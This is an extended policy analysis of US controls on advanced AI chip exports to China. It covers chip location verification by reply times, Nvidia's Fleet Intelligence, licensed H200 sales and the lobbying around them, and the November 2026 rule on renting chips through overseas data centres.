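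| Check | What it examines | Who could do it | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Whether the paperwork for a sample of chips agrees at every step | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | Low |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers and inventory in the building | BIS or an auditor | High |
| Live video | The same, from a distance | BIS or an auditor | Medium |
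| Random return requests | Whether the buyer can hand over particular chips at short notice | BIS or an auditor | High |
| Reply times | How far away a chip can be | The chipmaker builds the system; exporters or buyers run it at BIS's request | High |
| Stricter customer checks | Who owns the buyer | The exporter or an auditor | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Whether the exporter made them properly | An auditor | Medium |
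| Line of business | Whether the declared use suits the buyer | The exporter | Low |

The "high" rating for on-site inspection seems generous after the Super Micro case, unless inspectors take the precautions that Avellar and Grunewald recommend. Random return requests look stronger. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the buyer a day or two to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office. The buyer could not know in advance which chips BIS would want. If it had diverted a fifth of its chips, ten randomly chosen chips would include at least one diverted chip 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). Embassy staff would still need to examine each chip, since someone could send a replica or swap the serial number.

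Removing a few chips would not disturb a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American computing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. The greater obstacle is that BIS has no register of which company owns which chip.

BIS is also short of money and staff, so Avellar and Grunewald want companies and independent auditors to do much of the work. Exporters can check their customers cheaply, but in the Super Micro case an exporter's own executive was allegedly part of the scheme. A sales department would have a harder time overruling outside auditors. However, no system for accrediting them exists yet, and if exporters chose and paid them, an auditor who found too many problems might lose business.

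### How a chip can show where it is

In the reply-time check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns the result, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. The signature proves which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

The time gives a maximum distance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways:

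maximum distance ≈ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It could be in a data centre in Johor but not in China, because a reply over fibre from Sanya, on China's southern tip nearly 2,000 kilometres away, would take about 20 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from China or from Johor over a slow network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it has moved.

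Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators could use unusual network routes to make a chip seem farther away or closer than it is, or could take control of a landmark. Fast private lines are a danger mainly when the system estimates distance from typical internet speeds. A limit based on how fast a signal can physically travel is harder to fool, but it is also looser, so it works best with many landmarks close to where the chips should be.

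The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100.

However, a chip in a box cannot reply, and Company-1 claimed that its servers were in storage. Reply times would have helped only if the rules set a deadline. If every chip had to reply within three months of delivery, for example, any servers bought in 2024 that had not replied would have been overdue by the August 2025 audit. The compliance team could then have treated the missing replies as a warning, whatever it found in the warehouse.

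### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that could provide some of this feedback. Fleet Intelligence, which a data-centre operator installs on its servers, reports which chips the operator has, where they are, how heavily they are used and whether they are healthy. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling while operators could decline to use it.

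Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November it extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States so that they could "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. CBS News reports that the requirement covers only some of these companies.

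Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as many as Company-1 alone seems to have bought, and less than 1 per cent of the 14 million or so AI chips that American companies were deploying in 2025. A trading company that does not call itself a cloud provider would apparently fall outside the new requirement. Older chips are also a weak point. According to Nvidia, the software runs on the H100 and H200, but only the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations can use it to prove cryptographically that they are genuine. Of the three chips in the Super Micro indictment, only the B200 could do so.

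The customer installs the software, and Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user. A dishonest customer could enrol the chips it still has and leave out those it has sold. The reports would then be true but incomplete, so someone has to compare the number of chips enrolled with the number delivered. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to Super Micro, and Super Micro knows which servers went to which buyer, so the two companies would have to combine their records. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply.

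The Chip Security Act would replace Nvidia's choice of customers with a general rule. The bipartisan bill would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced AI chips for export. It allows any method that is "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, which could include measuring reply times. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald described it that September.

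### Objections to mandatory tracking

Nvidia's main objection has been about security. In August 2025 it argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a strong argument against a switch for disabling chips remotely, but a much weaker one against a location check, which only has to report where a chip is. Fleet Intelligence cannot turn off a chip. Any extra software still creates some risk, but Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, so they can examine it.

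Nvidia has also argued that smuggled servers are often of little lasting use, because their owners get no official support or software updates. This no doubt makes them less attractive, but if prosecutors are right, Chinese buyers still took at least $510 million of such servers in about three weeks.

Avellar and Grunewald agree with sceptics that some skilled smugglers will get around any tracking system, but argue that a check is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. They want regulators to combine several checks, so that a smuggler has to defeat all of them at once. They also point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Regulators could make the same mistake with chips if they monitored the enrolled ones closely but didn't check how many were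 missing.

A harder problem is that a location check cannot recover a chip or disable it. By the time a missing response looks suspicious, the chip may have been in China for months. A seller can limit the damage by capping the total value of delivered chips that have not yet responded to a check. With a cap of $100 million, Company-1 could not have received all of another $510 million of servers that spring until most of them had responded from the right place. However, honest buyers whose buildings were late would have to wait for their next delivery.

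## Licensed sales to China: when the government changes the goal

Location checks, audits and site visits all compare where a chip is with where the law allows it to be. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would be allowed to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 computes at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Earlier that year Alan Hao Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling H200s to China.

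### The terms of sale

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review licence applications for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and similar chips case by case. Until then, its officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the main conditions. Sales must not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

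The government's 25 per cent share was legally awkward because, as the Congressional Research Service has pointed out, the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute forbids BIS to charge for export licences. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, warned the company that it could not lawfully hand over a share of its profits, according to a congressman's account of his testimony, as reported in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The chips have to enter the United States for testing, so the administration instead charges a 25 per cent import tariff when they arrive. The government now earns money from a trade that it is supposed to limit. This conflict of interest resembles that of Nvidia's salespeople, who inspected their own customers, though BIS itself does not keep the money.

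### Approved, sold and delivered

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and together they could buy 31 per cent of the approved chips.

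Far fewer chips arrived. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's government was the main obstacle. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase separately. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance and Tencent first received roughly 10,000 chips each. By early November several large internet companies had about that many, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while some 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import.

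Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, all from chips of the H200's generation. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $35,000, that is 70,000 to 95,000 chips. At the same prices, the stockpile in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia may not yet have counted those chips as sold, or the two unnamed people who gave the stockpile's size may be wrong. Either way, there were probably tens of thousands of licensed chips in mainland China by November. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

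The table compares these figures with smuggling estimates. It converts them to H200s by processing speed, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 H200s and an MI325X as about 1.3.

| Flow to China | Chips | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed: approved by May 2026 | 879,000 | 880,000 or somewhat more |
| Licensed: sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | 70,000 to 95,000 | The same |
| Smuggled: central estimate for 2024 | 140,000 | Probably no more than 140,000 |
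| Company-1's purchases from Super Micro, if all went to China | 40,000 to 67,000 | 67,000 to 92,000 |

Commerce approved about six times as many chips in half a year as smugglers moved in all of 2024, based on the central estimate of smuggling. But the licensed chips that had reached the mainland by November may well have been fewer than the smuggled ones. That comparison is shaky because the smuggling estimate is so uncertain.

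### The larger flow counts as safe

Suppose Alibaba installs 10,000 H200s in a data centre near Shanghai. An analyst whose control-structure model has diversion as its only hazard would record a case of diversion if a trading company had smuggled the chips in, but no hazard if BIS had licensed them, because they would be there legally. The model would therefore have shown no added danger if BIS had approved all 3.4 million chips. It might even have shown an improvement, since Chinese companies would have had less reason to smuggle.

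An analyst should derive the hazard from the loss rather than from the law. If the loss is that a hostile army gains dangerous abilities, the hazard might be that a supplier of that army has enough compute to develop them. BIS can cause this by granting a licence, so the analyst can list "BIS approves a sale to a military supplier" as an unsafe control action. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supports this wording, because it sets a policy of restricting exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, as quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. The analyst must still decide how much compute is enough, which people will dispute.

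Licensed chips can also reach buyers they were not meant for. Nvidia named two companies in its applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, calls fakes. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). A Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October although it was on an American blacklist. Teter reportedly told House members that he knew of no checks by Nvidia on H200s after they reached China, so the company had little feedback to help it notice such cases.

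### One government with several goals

In November 2026 American departments disagreed publicly about the purpose of the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). Citing unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Trump approved action against suspected diverters in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time. Lutnick reportedly warned that such action would "start a trade war with China". Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but Trump later defended Lutnick, saying that Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations with China.

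When the new export rule appeared that month, Commerce said in an unusual attached note that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*.

Commerce was much faster to approve exports than to restrict them. Kessler pushed his staff to clear H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to a report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. An overworked agency would be slow at both tasks, so Commerce probably had a different goal, namely good trade relations.

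Bessent's position was not entirely consistent. He said Trump had made it very clear that China should not get any Nvidia chip above the H100, eleven months after Trump had cleared the H200 for sale there. In July 2025, when the administration allowed sales of the H20, a slower chip it had blocked in April, Bessent described the restriction as "a negotiating chip", according to *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025).

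If Caputo and Curi are right, the government took so long to act on Megaspeed because Commerce weighed the information it had against a trade truce. An analyst who draws the government as one box would miss this conflict and attribute the delay to missing information. The diagram therefore needs separate boxes, each with its own goal, for Commerce, which operates the licensing system, the departments that can object, and the president, who can overrule them all. The Wire China (2025) adds that cuts at the National Security Council, the body best placed to settle such conflicts, had removed much of the expertise that used to drive export policy.

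### Lobbying as an upward arrow

Nvidia tried to change the goal the government set for it. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling older chips to China would keep the country dependent on the United States. Teter's team then negotiated with BIS over the licences that would put Huang's agreements with Trump into effect (Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense*). Huang has also told House members that Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom before the H200 decision, though the timing alone does not establish that the gift influenced the decision.

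In January 2026 Teter joined a call with more than a dozen officials who were drafting the licence conditions and reportedly said of Trump, "He wants this to go fast." The draft required a seller to identify its cloud customers before shipping any chips and to vet any buyer that wanted more than a few thousand. Teter called the cloud requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia wanted vetting to begin at tens of thousands of chips, according to Freedom Bunker.

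Commerce gave Nvidia the draft conditions, and Nvidia collected edits from two buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance. At Kessler's request, Teter presented their views to the American agencies, according to a committee summary in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The department says that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants and that the final ones protected national security. There is good reason for such discussions, since a condition that no buyer can meet amounts to a refusal.

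Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry shows lobbying as feedback to the legislature. That is adequate when a company supplies facts. If Nvidia tells BIS how many chips Huawei can make, it is trying to change the agency's process model, and BIS can check the number against other sources. But "He wants this to go fast" contains no fact about chips or buyers. It is a message to officials to give speed more weight, and no inspection could show it to be wrong.

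The analyst can represent such pressure with a second loop that reverses the roles, with Nvidia as the controller and export policy as the process it acts on. Nvidia's goal is to sell more chips, its control actions are meetings, arguments and proposed wording, and its feedback is the next draft of the conditions. Both loops operate at once, so BIS can refuse Nvidia a licence while Nvidia asks the president to change BIS's instructions. The analyst can then look for unsafe control actions that neither loop would reveal alone, such as BIS dropping a check it considers necessary because the company has appealed to the president.

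Congress has considered making itself another controller. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give it 30 days to block particular licences by joint resolution, according to Forkast. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call (2026)). The bill would make it harder to change the goal in a private meeting. But a joint resolution normally needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Nvidia also lobbies Congress.

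### Dependence, or a stronger rival

Supporters of the sales argue that a Chinese developer who buys Nvidia's chips is not helping Huawei improve its own, which is the argument ASML's Dassen makes about lithography machines. They add that Nvidia can spend its Chinese profits on designing better chips, and that developers who write their software for Nvidia's hardware will find it hard to switch to other chips. Huang says that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only makes them stronger abroad.

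Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies depend on these chips. By October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier.

Critics answer that those companies want the chips because they lack compute, and that the sales relieve this shortage. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. US output would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. A B300 is roughly 2.4 times as fast as an H200 on 16-bit numbers, so the approved chips would equal about 370,000 B300s, or three to five times Huawei's estimated output for the year. By January, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered two million H200s, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, compares to the compute of one developer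 the size of OpenAI. Some of this compute could serve the army, since the same chips can train chatbots and software for drones.

The effect of American sales depends largely on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei can make very few, the sales add a lot of compute and it is not much of a competitor to hold back. If it can make millions, the sales add proportionally less and competing for its customers matters more. Published estimates of Huawei's output vary too widely to settle this.

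Beijing's behaviour counts against the argument from dependence. Officials let in limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s for training AI models, where Chinese chips are weakest, and want companies to run the finished models on Chinese processors. This policy lets Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips where domestic ones fall short, while Huawei keeps its customers. The argument would be stronger if the Chinese government let buyers choose.

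### Whether the controls make AI safer

Both sides want the United States to stay ahead of China. Hendrix records that at the December hearing Senator Tim Scott spoke of a "race to control machine intelligence", and Senator Warren treated AI regulation as separate from keeping American chips away from China's military. An AI system that its developers cannot control is dangerous whichever country they work in.

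Suppose BIS refuses to license the sale of 100,000 H200s to Alibaba, and Nvidia sells them to an American developer instead. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips can complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month in either country. The refusal changes who trains the model, but it reduces the risk of an accident only if the American developer is more careful than Alibaba or has better oversight.

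Limiting chip sales to China might make frontier AI safer. California can require a developer there to publish a safety framework, but no American authority can require the same of Alibaba, though the Chinese government can set its own rules. If fewer companies can train frontier models, fewer have to agree on precautions. A developer with a long lead could also use some of that time for testing. But American developers also compete with one another, so a lead over China gives a developer no extra time if its closest rival is American.

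The controls could also reduce total training if refused chips found no other buyer, which is unlikely while demand exceeds supply. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, if the figure is right, are an exception, though China's import policy rather than American export controls has kept them in storage. Together they could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in five days.

So far, the controls mainly affect who builds frontier AI models, and any benefit to safety depends on what those developers do. None of the licence conditions BIS announced in January concerns the models a buyer trains, and the independent laboratory tests only the chips. BIS could address safety more directly by making it a licence condition that the buyer report its largest training runs or test its models for dangerous abilities. BIS would then need a way to check whether the buyer complied, and it would have to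 defend the condition against a seller that objected even to naming its cloud customers.

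## The November 2026 US rule on renting out AI chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. Its engineers could log in from Beijing, train an AI model and download it. Because the chips never left the data centre, neither an inspector nor a location check would have found anything wrong. On 19 November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule to close this gap, mainly by requiring chip sellers to find out who will rent the chips.

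### How renting became a way round the controls

American export rules cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that a company exports none of these by letting customers use its computers over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" based in China or Macau. But the wording did not expressly cover a data centre that bought chips for itself and rented them to such an entity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia did this, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the largest importers of AI chips.

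In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that chips rented abroad would provide about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The 24 and 31 per cent figures depend on how many chips Huawei makes and how many are smuggled into China. Estimates of both vary widely, but even 12 per cent would be a large share.

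BIS now maintains that some of this renting was illegal all along. It reads "for an entity" as having always covered chips that a Chinese company bought through somebody else, and chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the compute. Holland & Knight notes that BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 control under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. A seller who had read the advice of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to believe these rentals were legal.

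Under this reading, if Alibaba used more than half of one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres, the chips there may have needed a licence even if none went to China. Investigators could then make a case about those chips without knowing what was in the unopened boxes.

### What a seller now has to find out

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It concerns restricted companies, meaning those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide these companies with more than 12,000,000 *aggregate TPP*, the sum of the TPP of all the chips they can use.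 According to the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau will consider each application case by case.

An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a tenant's chips among several buildings, because BIS counts *linked data centres* together. These are separate sites on a network that lets them share resources and workloads as if they were one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the compute for restricted companies apart from the rest. This is sensible, but it gives operators a reason to describe sites as separate when they still work together.

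The limit also applies to indirect use. Even when a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rents the chips, the seller needs a licence if it knows that this tenant is training AI models for a restricted company, helping to train them, or providing models to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), sellers and data centres may therefore have to learn about their customers' customers. Read literally, the condition on providing models could cover a European start-up that rents a thousand chips and sells a chatbot to one firm in Shanghai.

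A seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Foundries face a similar presumption about the chips they make. When Megaspeed seemed reluctant to open its boxes, Nvidia had to judge for itself how much that mattered, but a seller must now stop and find out more if a data centre refuses to discuss its tenants.

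After delivery, the duty passes to whoever has the chips. If a data centre later takes on a restricted tenant and exceeds the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the machines don't move. A seller who ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and points out that applying by then is not enough. The provision covers any operator that provides a "significant volume" of compute, which BIS did not define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls more than 12,000,000 TPP a reasonable reading. An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which mainly threaten its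 next delivery of chips. This would deter a growing company much more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

The rule excludes *commercial recommender systems*, software that only ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as the system that chooses the next video on a social media app. Anything that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The seller must tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks the seller has made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exclusion by giving operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

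BIS reasons that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the chips used for them can also train a language model, and a tenant can switch between the two without changing the hardware. The exclusion therefore works reliably only if the operator knows what its tenant is running, and that knowledge is often limited.

### Licences for five countries

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the buyer will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. A sale is exempt if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month.

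According to National Law Review, each report must name the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This information is useful to BIS, which has no register of who owns which chip. But the list does not include serial numbers, so although BIS will know how many chips an American company has received in Johor, it could not recognise one of them in a warehouse elsewhere.

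Despite the exemption, American clouds still need a licence to rent chips to some customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres run by American companies. For example, an American cloud in Malaysia can buy chips without a country licence, but it needs a licence to give ByteDance access to more than 12,000,000 TPP for training language models.

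BIS also threatens to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion and to lower their status under the export rules. An analyst at BIS might draw the Malaysian government as a controller below BIS and above Malaysia's data centres. Malaysian officials would probably draw it differently, since they have their own trade law and answer to their own parliament.

### How the information travels

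BIS has now asked one set of companies to control another. The table shows each link, with the information that should return.

| Who acts on whom | Control action | Feedback | How the feedback can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS on the seller | Grants or refuses a licence; punishes violations | Licence applications, monthly reports, and records if BIS asks | A seller that sees no problem does not apply, so BIS never considers the sale |
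| The seller on the data centre | Ships or holds an order | An account of the data centre's customer checks | The operator describes its procedures but not its customers, or a server maker does not pass the account on |
| The data centre on its tenant | Accepts, limits or drops the tenant | Ownership documents, billing records | The tenant hides its owner, or the operator rents out only space and power |
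| The tenant on its own customers | Sells them compute or AI models | What they say about themselves | Nobody asks them |

A fact about a tenant has to pass from the tenant to the data centre, then to the seller, and then to BIS. If, for illustration, each of the first three passes on an awkward fact 80 per cent of the time, it reaches BIS about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 51 per cent). A tenant with something to hide would pass on such facts less often.

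Law firms differ slightly on what the seller must collect. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, in National Law Review, concludes that the seller must obtain the data centre's own screening of its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the seller must obtain information about the data centre's screening practices and procedures. A seller that receives only a description of the procedures cannot tell whether they have ever caught anyone. Super Micro's auditors were in a similar position when they relied on what the buyer chose to show them.

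Early signs from Malaysia suggest that data centres may be a weak link. In late November the country's investment ministry still lacked details from operators about their China-based customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose this information and most were bound by confidentiality agreements. He added that companies that provide only the building and its services may know little about who ultimately uses the chips.

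By the earlier test, such a landlord has a legal goal and the power to disconnect its tenant, but poor feedback. BIS can make the landlord liable, but liability will not show it who is logged in to the machines. The landlord would have to secure the right to that information in its leases. Katten recommends that data centres demand statements about how tenants will use the chips, forbid resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit, suspend or dismiss a tenant.

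Malaysia plans its own disclosure law, which would require data centres to report their electricity use and the number of chips they import. Officials could then compare the two figures, a check that might have exposed Super Micro's customer. But the government does not expect to put the bill before parliament until 2027, and the chip disclosures will cover only chips under American controls.

BIS can also send information down the chain. WilmerHale describes a provision that lets BIS tell a company that particular items need a licence for particular buyers or destinations. If BIS had used such a power in mid-2025, it could have told every server maker to stop supplying Megaspeed, without waiting for a committee to add the company to the Entity List. It would have needed the information and the wish to act.

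The government's willingness to act is less certain than its power to do so. Other departments wrote the rule, but Commerce handles the licence applications, and it had shown little eagerness to restrict exports. Because it reviews applications case by case, it can approve most of them without changing the rule. Its licensing decisions will therefore be a better guide to the policy than the threshold is.

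### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

National Law Review puts the H100 at 15,832 TPP, so a data centre exceeds the limit with

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. At the $300,000 per server assumed for Super Micro's customer, they would cost about $28 million. They would need roughly 1.3 megawatts, including cooling, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance directed sellers' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The equivalent in Nvidia's newer chips is 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

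TPP measures speed, while laws on AI safety usually measure the total arithmetic in a training run. To convert one into the other, divide by the bit length of the operations and multiply by the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves. With 16-bit numbers and a share of 40 per cent, a tenant at the limit performs

(12,000,000 ÷ 16) × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 = 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second

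Any mixture of chips with that TPP gives the same result. Some developers now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which would double the speed if the chips were used equally well.

| Size of training run | Time at the limit, 16-bit | Time at the limit, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 90 days | 45 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold | 386 days | 193 days |
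| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, California's threshold | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and its developer must notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A restricted company that stays below BIS's limit at one data centre would take more than a year to reach the European threshold with 16-bit training, and would probably give up long before reaching the Californian one.

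The low limit makes it hard to rent enough chips for a frontier training run without needing a licence. Finishing such a run in 97 days takes 30,000 H100s, about 40 times the limit. Even if the data centre reported only a tenth of its size, a seller should notice. The transition period is a more immediate gap. A company that was already renting 30,000 H100s on 19 November could perform about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 17 February, almost enough to reach the Californian threshold.

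A tenant could train a useful model while staying below the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. This would take about five months on 758 H800s. DeepSeek-V3 is no longer at the frontier, but a tenant could also use the chips to adapt somebody else's model for military work, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

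The older control covers some of these smaller tenants. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a data centre, it is below the new limit but uses more than half of the compute, so the older control applies under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. If it rents 5,000 out of 50,000, only the new control applies. Neither control covers a tenant that rents 700 chips in a data centre of 50,000.

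Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 500 H100s in the same building would together exceed the limit, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer on whether the operator must add up their chips. If it must, a large cloud provider might need a licence to serve many small Chinese firms that could never train a frontier model together. Otherwise, a company could try to split its rental among firms whose common owner is hard to find.

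A restricted company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. No operator would see more than a tenth of the total, and the rule doesn't require anyone to add up a company's rentals across unconnected sites. Training one large model across those sites would be difficult, and connecting them might make them count as linked. The company could still run finished models at the sites or train a smaller model at each.

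The rule is therefore both too broad and too narrow to address the hazard of unmonitored training runs. A Chinese retailer that uses 800 H100s to answer customers' questions needs a licensed supplier, even though it doesn't train any models. Section 744.24 doesn't cover a developer in Europe or the Gulf that rents 100,000 chips for its own models, unless those models go to a restricted company. BIS chose the limit to keep compute from particular countries, and a tenant's nationality is a poor indicator of whether its training run is dangerous.

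### Earlier plans for checking cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a different scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They modeled it on the rules that require banks to establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. Government and industry would agree on a compute threshold for frontier training and revise it as the technology changed. Cloud providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to close the gap in the export controls and warn officials of sudden advances in AI.

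They argued that regulators can control rented compute more precisely than chips that have been sold, because a provider can adjust a customer's access at any time. Reports would also take a shorter route, since the cloud provider would send them directly to the government. BIS instead relies largely on the seller, because its established powers concern goods. A data centre abroad might never deal with BIS if its suppliers decided no licence was needed.

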